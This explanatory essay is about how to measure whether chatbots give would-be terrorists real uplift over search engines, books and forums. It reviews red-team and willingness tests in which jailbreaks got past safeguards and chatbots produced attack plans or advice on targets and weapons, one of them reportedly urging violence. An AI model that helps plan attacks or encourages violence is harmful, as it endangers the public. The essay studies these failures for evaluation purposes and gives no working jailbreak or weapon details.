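# Counterfactual baselines for judging whether chatbots give terrorists real uplift

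## What does it mean to say that a chatbot gives a terrorist uplift?

In research on AI misuse, uplift is the difference between what a person can achieve with an AI system and what the same person could achieve without it. If a would-be attacker uses a chatbot to find something that a search engine would have turned up just as quickly, the chatbot gives no uplift.

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out written requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which a developer builds by training software on an enormous amount of text, including chemistry, engineering, military history and other material that a violent person could use. To prevent such use, developers give the model extra training so that it refuses harmful requests, and they filter both what users type and what the model returns. Users still find wordings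 that get past these safeguards. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its files, users can often remove the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the files.

People fear the use of chatbots in attacks partly because plotters have begun to use them. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive, and they allege that the suspect used AI in the planning. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, describes the case and counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) accept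 that chatbots can make some terrorist activities faster and easier, but see limited evidence that they significantly improve what terrorists can do. Both can be right, because the ICCT's count includes plots whether or not the plotter would have got just as far with Google.

### Outcome with, minus outcome without

Written out, the definition is a subtraction:

uplift = outcome with the chatbot − outcome without the chatbot

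A chatbot's uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with it and what the same person would have achieved, at the same task and the same time, had it not been available. If the person or the time differed, the comparison could be between a chemistry student and a plumber, or between today's chatbot and the search engine of some years ago. A person without the chatbot still has web search, books, forums and acquaintances, so the baseline is what the person could achieve with those.

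Researchers who study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons build this comparison into their definitions of uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the increase in a non-expert's ability that comes from the model, beyond what public tools provide. The study, conducted for Amazon, had 527 non-experts write plans for CBRN attacks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses what conventional tools already enable as its baseline. In counter-terrorism, help also counts as uplift if the person could have reached the same result alone, but later or with a smaller chance of success.

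A definition can also set the date of the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited use of the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. A chatbot could reach that threshold and still add little to what a person can do with today's web.

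Nobody can observe how a person's single attempt at a task would turn out both with and without the chatbot, and a second attempt would benefit from practice. Researchers therefore compare groups. They randomly assign people to a treatment arm, which works with the chatbot, or a control arm, which works without it, and subtract the control arm's average result from the treatment arm's. Because assignment is random, the arms should start out roughly alike in skill and patience, so the control arm can stand in for the counterfactual. It does so well only if its members have the tools that a real attacker would have.

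Uplift trials measure an average effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, warns that an average effect near zero can hide large effects in some subgroups. This is a problem when studying terrorism, because the worry is about a few determined people and the volunteers are mostly students.

The same guidelines note that the word "baseline" causes confusion because some researchers also use it for a measurement of the participants before they get the AI. People improve at a task by repeating it, so a before-and-after gain is not the same as uplift. In the Amazon study, for example, one group wrote an attack plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, but no group revised a plan without the model. The gain between the two days therefore includes any improvement that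 a second day's work would have produced without the model. Gupta and colleagues also compared separate groups on the first day, which avoids this problem, and required an improvement on both comparisons before they counted it as material.

### Two points, or twice as likely

Suppose 2% of people who attempt some task succeed without a chatbot and 4% succeed with one. The absolute uplift is the difference, two percentage points. The relative uplift is the ratio, two, which means the chatbot doubles the chance of success. Both figures are correct, but they leave very different impressions. If 1,000 people try with the chatbot, it accounts for about 20 extra successes. If ten try, it most likely accounts for none. If the rates were 40% and 42% instead, the absolute uplift would still be two points, but the ratio would be only 1.05.

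Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio U = HAI / H, the performance of the human with AI divided by the performance of the human alone. The ratio has no units, so it can be used to compare a study that counts correct answers with one that grades plans. When the baseline is zero, any success with AI makes U infinite, which they treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But a control arm with no successes does not prove that the true chance of success is zero. If that chance is 2%, a control arm of 40 people will still produce no successes about 45% of the time.

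Gupta and colleagues used the difference instead. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, or ten percentage points on a scale of 0 to 100%. The invented chatbot falls far short of that, as does one that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%. Yet the second chatbot's sixfold increase exceeds the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that should concern a safety researcher. Neither rule is wrong, because half a percentage point may matter a great deal for an attack that could kill thousands but may not for one that kills nobody nine times out of ten.

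Some published ratios are odds ratios rather than ratios of percentages. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices worked on biology problems on a computer, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure is that they were 4.16 times more accurate, but 17 divided by 5 is 3.4. The 4.16 compares the odds of success in each arm, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An odds ratio is always further from one than the plain ratio. The absolute gain was about twelve percentage points.

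Relative and absolute uplift can also rank attackers differently. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that states and groups with similar resources may gain less in relative terms because their baseline is already high, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms once specialists and advanced laboratories use it. Lone actors gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their limited expertise and the physical work still constrain them.

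### Five claims that people run together

Talk of chatbots "helping terrorists" tends to merge five separate claims:

1. The chatbot has the information.
2. It hands the information over instead of refusing.
3. The answer is correct.
4. The person can act on it.
5. The person could not have got the same help elsewhere, or not as quickly or as reliably.

Only the last of the five claims distinguishes uplift from ordinary help. The other four are true even when a chatbot explains how to mend a bicycle puncture, which anyone could learn from a library book. The last claim is not sufficient by itself either, because advice available nowhere else is useless if it is wrong or the reader cannot follow it.

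Each claim needs its own evidence. Exam-style tests of a model show what information it can produce. Tests that send it harmful requests show whether it refuses. ICCT cites several, including one in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, put terrorism-related prompts to 27 models. To find out whether an answer is correct, an expert has to check it or someone has to try it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices. On one task, participants who had chatbots ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the chatbots often gave wrong answers.

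Whether a person can act on a chatbot's answer depends on their experience with chatbots as well as with the task. One of the 16 experts whom Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing the AI alone, people without it, and people with it. If the AI alone does as well as the person with the AI, the person may only be passing on its output. If the AI alone does better, the person is failing to obtain or use some of the help it could give.

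The Amazon study is the clearest example of the difference between a good answer and uplift. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or above in 19% to 69% of the cases they rated, depending on the type of weapon, well over the study's 10% threshold for all four types. Yet the study confirmed material uplift over a search engine only for radiological weapons. It tested a pre-release version of the model. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

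### Which outcome?

A figure for uplift means little without a stated outcome. The easiest outcome to measure is information found, for instance the number of questions a person answers correctly. Researchers can also record how long the work takes and how many errors it contains, or ask experts to grade a written plan. Gupta and colleagues had technical specialists score the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, while specialists in terrorism, the military and law enforcement estimated how likely security forces were to stop the plot. Finished physical tasks are closer to a real attack than plans are, but for ethical reasons they have to be harmless ones that demand similar skills. No trial can measure an attack itself. The plans in the Amazon study were never carried out, so its casualty figures are expert guesses.

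Whether a chatbot gives uplift can depend on which outcome is measured. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 5.2% of the novices with chatbots finished the core laboratory sequence, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a gap well within the range of chance. But those with chatbots succeeded at one of the tasks about six days sooner and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial therefore found uplift in speed on one task, but none in finishing the sequence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for replacing the single yes-or-no verdict with measures of success at several points along a task, together with a record of how people used the AI. The biosecurity review proposes a similar division, into finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

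Nearly all of these measures miss a chatbot's effect on whether someone attempts an attack. Trials give every participant a task, so they start with people who are already trying. A chatbot that encouraged a hesitant person to go ahead could increase the number of attacks without making any attacker more competent. Under the definition, that would count as uplift if the outcome is an attack, but not if it is the quality of a plan.

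### Negative uplift

The result of this subtraction can be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift" a misnomer because some studies find that AI does not improve performance, and the 2026 guidelines for trials prefer "treatment effect", which does not presuppose an improvement. Gupta and colleagues studied people using a model to write a plan from scratch and to revise one they already had. In at least one of the four weapon domains, scores with the model were better for one of these tasks and worse for the other, and both differences were statistically significant.

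A chatbot can set a plot back, most obviously by giving wrong answers, which waste time and materials and are hard for a novice to spot. False confidence may do more damage to the plot than any single mistake, because a fluent, well-organised answer can persuade someone to skip a check that a confusing forum thread would have prompted. It could also push someone into acting who would otherwise have given up, which is worse for the public even if the attack then fails.

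Using a chatbot also leaves traces. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026) describes a case unrelated to terrorism in which OpenAI flagged a user's threats to kill an ex-girlfriend and a referral to the FBI led to an arrest. Detection does not always lead to an arrest. OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that its automated system had detected the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack, and that it banned the account in June 2025 after human review. It did not alert the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning.

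The baseline matters as much for the traces a person leaves as for the information they get. Search engines and forums keep records too, so only the extra exposure counts against the chatbot, and a person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no conversation for a provider to flag. A study will detect these differences only if it measures the risk of getting caught. Experts in the Amazon study did assess that risk, but they judged it from the written plan, which doesn't show what its writer typed to produce it.

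## Why can a test without a comparison not show uplift?

Much of the public evidence on chatbots and terrorism comes from willingness tests, in which researchers send harmful requests to a chatbot and record whether it refuses or helps. A test of this kind usually produces one figure, the share of requests that the chatbot answered, whereas uplift is a difference between two. The argument against reading one as the other has three premises and a conclusion:

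1. Uplift is the outcome with the chatbot minus the outcome without it.
2. A willingness test records only what happens with the chatbot.
3. Nobody can work out the outcome without the chatbot from the outcome with it.
4. A willingness test therefore cannot show how large the uplift is, or whether there is any.

Whether chatbots make attacks more likely or more deadly depends on what would have happened without them. Someone could still reject the first premise by using "help" in its everyday sense, which doesn't require this comparison. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells a burglar a ladder has helped with the burglary, even if the shop next door sells ladders too, and a court may reasonably take that view. A company can likewise be at fault for a chatbot that discusses weapons with a violent teenager, whatever the teenager could have read elsewhere. But these are judgments about fault, and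 the sale's effect on the number of burglaries still depends on whether the burglar could have bought a ladder next door.

The second premise describes how these tests work, and if anything it makes them sound stronger than they are, because nobody in a willingness test tries to carry out a task. The researchers only read the chatbot's answers, or at most ask an expert whether they are right.

The third premise has exceptions. If a chatbot described a working method that nobody had published, the baseline would be close to zero, and evaluators could see without a control arm that the chatbot had added something. But terrorism tests rarely involve anything so new. Most of their questions are about recruitment, targets, weapons and explosives, which people wrote about long before chatbots existed.

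### The same score with two different baselines

Suppose researchers send 100 requests about field A to one chatbot and 100 requests about field B to another. Each chatbot gives usable answers to 75. The two chatbots score as equally dangerous on a willingness test. The researchers then ask the same person to look for the answers with a search engine, in the same amount of time. The person finds answers to 70 of the requests in field A, but only 15 in field B.

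| | Answered with the chatbot | Answered with search | Uplift in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 75 | 70 | 5 | 1.07 |
| Field B | 75 | 15 | 60 | 5 |

A score of 75 out of 100 shows only that the uplift lies between minus 25 points, if search would have answered everything, and plus 75, if search would have answered nothing. That range is too wide to be very useful. Ranking chatbots by score can also put them in the wrong order for uplift. A chatbot that answers 90 requests where search answers 88 adds two points, while one that answers 40 where search answers 5 adds 35, even though it fails or refuses more than half the time.

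A chatbot's high score may partly reflect a high baseline. Language models learn largely from public text, so they tend to do well on subjects that people have written a lot about, and search does well on those subjects too.

Even the five points in field A are a net figure. The chatbot might answer the same 70 requests as search and five more. Or it might reach the same total of 75 by missing 25 of the requests that search answered and answering all 30 that search missed. In the second case, someone with time to use both tools would gain far more than five answers. Researchers have to record which requests each tool answered to tell the two cases apart.

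The baseline also determines how much the safeguards help, because someone the chatbot refuses can go back to search. If the developers made both chatbots refuse everything, the person in field A would get 70 answers instead of 75, and the person in field B would get 15 instead of 75. A safety team with time to fix only one chatbot should choose the one in field B, but it couldn't learn this from the two willingness scores.

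### Comparing chatbots with chatbots

Researchers who run willingness tests usually compare one chatbot with another, or one way of asking with another. An early example is *Generating Terror*, which Gabriel Weimann and five co-authors published in CTC Sentinel (2024), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In July and August 2023 they tested five platforms, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard, on polarising content, disinformation, recruitment, tactical learning and attack planning. For each subject they drafted seven direct prompts and seven indirect ones, which might present the request as research for a story, and used one of each. They sent these ten prompts to every platform five times unaltered and five times with each of eight jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. This produced 2,250 responses.

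The team counted a response as a success if it engaged with the request and was relevant to it, even if it was vague, incorrect or unusable. By this definition, 50% of the responses were successes. The rate was 87% for polarising content, 30% for attack planning and 21% for recruitment. One of the tactical prompts asked how to treat a gunshot wound without medical help, which first-aid courses also cover. Indirect prompts succeeded 65% of the time and direct ones 35%, but the team had first discarded the indirect prompts that got no response, which probably widened the gap.

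The study's "control responses" came from the same chatbots without a jailbreak. They were designed to measure the effect of jailbreaking, so they cannot serve as the control arm needed to measure uplift. The overall success rate was 50% with a jailbreak and 49% without, and for attack planning jailbreaks lowered it from 44% to 28%. Measuring the effect of the chatbots themselves would require a comparison with somebody using a search engine, which the study did not include. The limitations it lists are the changing models, the small sample and the use of English only.

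Perplexity scored highest in that test, at 75%, and Bard lowest, at 31%. Perplexity is a search tool that summarises what it finds on the web, so the highest score may belong to the platform whose answers people could most easily have found on their own. The 2023 models and their scores are long out of date, but later tests have used much the same design.

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten chatbots. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland who were planning violence. According to AFP's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks*, eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, giving advice on targets and weapons. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

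A ranking like this can show how much two chatbots differ in uplift if both face the same requests, because a person's baseline is the same whichever one they use. If one gives 75 usable answers and the other gives 30, their uplifts differ by 45 answers for someone who relies on the chatbot alone. But the uplifts themselves could be 60 and 15, or 5 and minus 40, depending on how many usable answers the person would have found by searching.

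Besides ranking chatbots, CCDH called them a "powerful accelerant for harm". Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that a user can get from a vague violent impulse to a more detailed plan within minutes. An accelerant makes something go faster than it otherwise would, so this claim implies a comparison with a baseline. To support it, researchers would have to time how long a teenager takes to make a similar plan with a search engine instead of a chatbot.

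### "In a library or on the open web"

Google responded to the CCDH test with a claim about the baseline. A spokesperson told AFP that the researchers had tested an older model. The spokesperson said that in an internal review, the current model had responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts, and that anything "actionable" in its answers went no further than "what can be found in a library or on the open web".

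If that is right, the chatbot adds little to the information already available. It could still help a particular person a good deal, because information that "can be found" may be hard for that person to find. A librarian might find in five minutes what would take a 13-year-old a week, and the 13-year-old might give up on the second day. Neither Google's statement nor Ahmed's includes a measurement of what a person would achieve with the alternative.

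CCDH reported that one chatbot, Character.AI, actively encouraged violence and suggested using a gun on the chief executive of a health insurer. A library is also the wrong comparison for this finding, because books and search results may contain the same information but do not usually urge a particular reader to act. The right comparison is with the people and forums the teenager would otherwise have talked to, some of which encourage violence more than any chatbot does.

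Testers sometimes make Google's point about their own results. For *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026), analysts at the Center for Internet Security, an American nonprofit, tried a jailbreak strategy on three popular platforms between August and December 2025. They asked about attacks on infrastructure, explosive devices, targeting police and weak points at the US border, and all three platforms gave detailed information on every topic. The analysts write that ordinary open-source research would probably have found the same information. They still conclude that police and infrastructure operators must change how they assess and monitor threats.

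Those two statements can both be true if chatbots change something other than whether the information exists. For example, they might save time or bring in people who would never have bothered with the research. Both effects are plausible and would count as uplift, but a list of what the chatbots disclosed cannot confirm either.

### Hours rather than weeks or months

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, makes the most specific claim about time. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO staff randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. All four platforms' safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The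 investigators got past them with common techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours.

GAO randomly assigned platforms to scenarios, but it did not assign people to a treatment arm and a control arm, as a medical trial would. It also ran the test only once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Four successes out of four show that the safeguards can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often a less practised user would succeed.

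GAO did more than most testers to check the quality of the answers. Its staff did further research, visited sites and consulted experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, and concluded that the plans were viable. However, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and that, for another, investigators found high walls that would have hidden the targets.

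The test also shows how much a score depends on what the researchers count. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes a discussion between GAO and one of the companies about more than 300 prompts. By the company's count, a third of the prompts got benign answers and a third got refusals, while in other cases the model suggested something less harmful. The safeguards look fairly strong when each prompt is scored separately, but they failed completely if the measure is whether the investigators ended up with a plan. The second measure better reflects the situation of a determined attacker, who can keep asking.

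In its online summary of the report, GAO writes that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This is a proper claim of uplift because it compares the time needed to reach the same result with and without the platforms. If true, it would matter, because a plotter who plans faster gives the police less time to notice and has less time for second thoughts.

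The hours come from the tests, but the report's summary describes no comparable test for the weeks or months. It describes investigators prompting the platforms, experts helping to check the results and interviews with the companies, but nobody preparing a plan without AI. If the figure is an expert's estimate, it may well be right, because people with experience of investigations know roughly how long plots take. But real plots also take time because plotters hesitate, have jobs and argue with each other, and a chatbot does not remove those delays.

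The companies' replies, as quoted in news reports, did not fill the gap. None of those that Mascaro quotes gives a time for the slower route. Anthropic accepted that a persistent tester who lies about why they are asking can extract harmful material from a chatbot, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. FedScoop reports that it also disputed the comparison between models. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, pointed to their continuing work on safety.

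GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so a direct check would be to give the same assignment to similar investigators with a browser and no chatbot, and have the same experts judge their plans. GAO's sentence would be correct if these investigators needed three weeks, but if they needed two days, the chatbot would have saved about a day and a half.

### The 2023 dispute over open weights

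Biosecurity researchers had argued over a missing comparison three years earlier. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), by Gopal and colleagues, described a hackathon in which participants played attackers trying to find out how to obtain and release a pandemic virus. They typed openly malicious prompts into the ordinary version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and into a copy tuned to remove its safeguards.

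The ordinary version of the model usually refused, but the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire such agents, however strong the original safeguards.

The blogger 1a3orn objected in *Propaganda or Science* (2023) that the study had no group that tried the same assignment with only the internet. The hackathon's two models differed in their safeguards, so comparing them shows the effect of removing the safeguards. That supports one part of the conclusion, that a developer cannot rely on refusals once anyone can alter the model. But it does not show that the participants learned more from the altered model than they would have from a search engine, so the study cannot establish that releasing the weights would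 widen access to the virus.

In the online discussion of the study, another critic listed the ingredients of an imagined biological attack: published data about the pathogen, a search engine to find it, electricity, a laboratory and a great deal of hands-on training. No laboratory could work without electricity, but nobody holds the electricity company responsible for bioterrorism. A chatbot's instructions might be one more ingredient, and the critic asked whether the attack would fail without them.

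A defender of the study's concern replied that most terrorists are not especially competent, conscientious or creative. If so, a clear, well-organised version of public information could raise the risk. Both sides then discussed Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money, committed members and access to published chemistry. It meant to kill thousands, but the attack killed 13 people, partly because the gas was not pure enough.

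The defender took this to show that published information can be very hard to use, so a chatbot could still make a difference. The critic took it as proof that even complete instructions do not get a person through the practical work. An internet-only group in the hackathon could have shown whether the altered model explained things better than the web did, which is part of the defender's claim. The critic's claim would have remained untested, because no participant had to do anything physical.

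### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of objection into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask what an open-weight model adds to the risk that already exists from closed models and from older tools such as search engines, and they call the addition marginal risk. Their framework has six steps, which can be applied to terrorism as follows:

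1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies who would misuse the model and how. "Terrorists could use AI" is too vague to assess, but "a lone attacker uses an open-weight model to plan a bombing" is not.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** How often do people already attempt this without the model, and how often do they succeed?
3. **Assess the existing defences.** For a bombing, these include controls on materials, police surveillance and members of the public who report what they see.
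4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst asks how much harm the model adds once the existing risk and the existing defences are taken into account.
5. **Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.** Shops might tighten their checks, for example, or police might learn to recognise new signs of planning.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Readers can then see which guesses the conclusion depends on.

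A willingness test helps with the first step because it shows a way someone could misuse a chatbot. People then tend to treat its score as the result of the fourth step. GAO, for instance, specified its two scenarios carefully, but its "weeks or months" is a claim about the existing risk and needs its own evidence.

The third step separates marginal risk from uplift. Suppose a chatbot halves the time it takes to plan a bombing, which is a real uplift in planning. The marginal risk may be small if the plotter still has to buy materials from a shop that reports suspicious customers, but it may be large if the police usually catch such people during the planning. Two countries could therefore face different marginal risks from the same chatbot.

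Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to examine earlier studies of several kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that the research was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open-weight models. However, using the same framework, they judged that open image models had added considerably to the risk of sexual images made without the consent of the people shown.

The framework does not settle how to act while evidence for the fourth step is missing. The answer may depend on the kind of model. Waiting for evidence is riskier with an open-weight model, because the company cannot tighten the safeguards when evidence of harm appears, as it can with a chatbot it runs on its own servers.

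### What willingness tests are good for

Defenders of willingness tests can reply that the tests are useful because they measure safeguards. Developers promise that their chatbots will refuse certain requests, and only a test can show whether they do. When CCDH's researchers posed as 13-year-olds, they checked whether a chatbot would recognise a child who talked about violence and respond sensibly. The chatbot's response matters even if the child could have found the same advice elsewhere.

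The tests can also put a ceiling on uplift. If a chatbot gives usable answers to only 30 of 100 requests, it cannot add more than 30 points on those requests, even if the baseline is zero. The ceiling holds only for the wording and persistence the researchers tried. GAO's investigators, for example, got their plans from platforms that had refused them at first. Still, a willingness test costs little, and if a model scores low after a serious effort to get past its safeguards, researchers have good reason to spend the money for a full trial on another model.

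Critics of these tests can wrongly treat a missing baseline as evidence that there is no uplift. In the invented example, a willingness test without a search comparison would give the same result in field A, where the chatbot adds five points, as in field B, where it adds 60. "It is all on the internet anyway" is a claim about the size of the baseline, and it needs testing as much as the claim that chatbots save weeks. Google's library and GAO's "weeks or months" are, in effect, opposite guesses about what people can do without a chatbot.

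Few researchers have studied whether chatbots give terrorists uplift. Houser and Dong systematically reviewed the literature on terrorism and AI, and only one of the 28 studies touched on better access to information. They still expect terrorist organisations to use AI for their own purposes eventually. With so little research, the lack of published evidence for uplift is almost no help in judging whether it exists. Tests with a baseline are feasible, since Tech Against Terrorism has compared chatbots' answers to terrorism requests with web search, and biosecurity researchers have run randomised trials with a control arm.

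## What could a would-be attacker already find and use without a chatbot?

Would-be attackers had plenty to read long before chatbots. A history published by Europol, the European Union's police agency, traces modern instruction manuals back to anarchist groups of the late 1800s, and by the mid-1990s anyone with a modem could download such texts at home. Google says that its chatbot's answers go no further than a library or the open web. It may well be right, but that doesn't by itself show that the chatbot gives attackers no real uplift.

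Information is available if the public can reach it. It is findable if a particular would-be attacker would come across it and recognise it as what they need, given the languages they read, the search terms they know and the time they are willing to spend. It is usable if they could then carry out the task with it. Showing that information was already online establishes only that it was available. A chatbot that repeats public information could still give uplift by finding a passage the attacker would have missed or explaining one they would have misread.

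Nuclear threats show that people can find published information without being able to use it. The US Department of Justice (1997) knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device. About half included sketches, information or phrases from public sources, including thrillers. As far as the department knew, nobody had ever built a working nuclear device from published information. The people behind the threats lacked the materials and skill to build one, and some presumably only meant to frighten people.

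### Libraries and the open web

Those figures come from a study that Congress ordered after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. Senator Dianne Feinstein had proposed banning the spread of bomb-making information for criminal purposes, and Congress first wanted to know how much of that information was already public.

Nearly all bomb-making information was already available without a chatbot. In what they called a cursory search, officials found at least 50 publications in the Library of Congress that dealt mainly with making bombs. The FBI's explosives unit owned 48 underground publications, all easy to buy. One official opened a single website and found the titles of more than 110 texts. Books for soldiers, farmers and engineers contained information that was just as useful to a bomber.

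These counts show that the information was available, but much less about whether a beginner could find or use it. The searchers were officials who knew what they were looking for, and they counted texts without testing them on novices.

The Justice Department also looked at whether bombers used this material. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered literature that the suspects had got from the internet. Investigators could not always prove that a suspect had followed the text. Bombings in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department wrote that it had no empirical data on what share of the increase, if any, came from the greater availability of instructions. People now ask the same counterfactual question about chatbots.

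The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* explains that Congress later made it a crime to teach or distribute such information if the person intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that a recipient intends to use it that way. The law does not prohibit publishing the information without that intent or knowledge, so it remained available.

Ordinary sources can be enough for a patient reader. Anne Stenersen's *'Bomb-making for Beginners'* (2013) describes two such readers. Dhiren Barot, an al-Qaeda member in Britain, spent months on research and seems to have relied mainly on scientific articles, books and other open sources rather than on jihadist manuals. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, claimed to have spent 200 hours over two weeks finding and studying recipes for explosives online. Making the explosives took him another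 two months. Stenersen concludes that a dedicated person who can absorb and analyse the material does not depend on extremist manuals.

If Breivik's figures are right, a tool that found everything instantly would have saved him two weeks of searching but would not have shortened the two months of manufacture. Someone less obsessive, though, might give up if they had to spend those two weeks searching.

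Textbooks and professional manuals are probably the most reliable written sources, because people use them at work and would notice mistakes. Reading them also attracts little attention, since students and engineers read them too. Web searches leave records, but the police usually need some other reason before they check them.

### Manuals that extremist groups circulate

The training collections on jihadist websites added little to what was already available, but they saved readers much of the searching by gathering it in one place, in their own language. *The Internet* (Stenersen, 2008) studied this material. The best-known collection held about 300 documents in Arabic, some 10,000 pages in all, and its home page had recorded more than 390,000 visits by April 2007. Almost none of the material was secret. Much of it came from army field manuals and commercial handbooks, some of which sympathisers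 had translated, and veterans of earlier wars had written other parts.

Beginners also found more material online than they could sort through. Some sympathisers compiled manuals from the web without the experience to judge whether the instructions were right. The results were misleading and sometimes totally wrong, especially on biological and nuclear weapons. Other readers seldom pointed out the mistakes because they knew no more than the compilers. Forum members tended to praise any training material, good or bad, though one worried that someone had altered a series of lessons to injure whoever followed them.

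A beginner could fail even with accurate instructions. Some of the best material Stenersen reviewed was a set of well-made videos that showed most of a process step by step but omitted parts of it. She judged that an amateur could not have finished the job from the videos alone, but that someone with experience probably could. A forum member complained that people without advanced skills could learn nothing from another video by the same producers.

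Novices also got hurt. In 1996 two boys aged 11 and 14 were badly burned while following instructions from the internet. The Justice Department also quotes a user of an online discussion group who complained that a recipe posted there had nearly blown his arms off.

Neither Stenersen nor the department had experts count the mistakes in a sample of manuals, so this evidence gives no error rate, and it is unclear how often a novice would end up with instructions that work. The error rate matters for uplift because a chatbot that gets a third of its answers wrong would be an improvement on manuals that are wrong half the time, but not on manuals that are wrong a tenth of the time.

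A little evidence suggests that taking down one site does little to make a manual unavailable. By March 2007 the links on the big collection's home page had long been dead, but it seemed to Stenersen that its contents still made up a large part of the training material in circulation, presumably because people had saved copies and kept reposting them. This was one observer's impression rather than a test of removal, and it is unclear why the links died. Removal could have a larger effect on how easy a manual is to find. A beginner who clicked on a dead link might have found another copy in a minute or might have lost interest, and nobody measured which.

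Owning a bomb-making manual is riskier for an attacker than owning a chemistry textbook. The Justice Department considered possession of such a manual to be, in many cases, strong circumstantial evidence that a bomber had used its instructions.

### Forums and messaging channels

A reader who gets stuck can ask other people online. Stenersen followed an explosives course for beginners that an anonymous instructor started on a jihadist forum in April 2011. The instructor posted ten lessons, set homework and answered questions for a month, then disappeared. By November the course had 19,198 views, but only 58 members had posted in the discussion. Nine of them had written more than ten comments, and six had submitted answers to the exam. Some silent readers may have learnt a lot, but Stenersen puts the number of active participants at ten or twenty at most.

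Stenersen argues that the main strength of these forums is that they offer a place to learn, rather than their technical content, which a determined person could find elsewhere. This may attract less dedicated people who lack the skill or patience for research and do not know where to start. The forums resemble a chatbot more than anything else in the baseline does, because both let a beginner ask a basic question and then a follow-up, though a chatbot does not disappear after a month. Any uplift chatbots give unskilled people may come from this kind of help, which a test that only checks whether a fact appears on the web would miss.

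The forums' teachers were often not very good. The self-appointed experts Stenersen observed in the earlier study seemed to have little or no practical experience. They could easily gain a reputation for expertise because the discussion stayed so basic, and fear of surveillance helped keep it that way. One instructor said a question-and-answer session would use only published literature, since the enemy had known its contents for more than 20 years.

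That fear was justified, because intelligence services watched the forums and the authorities had tracked down and arrested some members. Administrators deleted e-mail addresses and other personal details that members let slip. When somebody asked in July 2006 how to join the fighting, another member replied that the forum was not a safe place to ask, and the administrators closed the discussion the next day. Stenersen suggests that many participants were curious teenagers and internet activists, while members of real cells stayed away.

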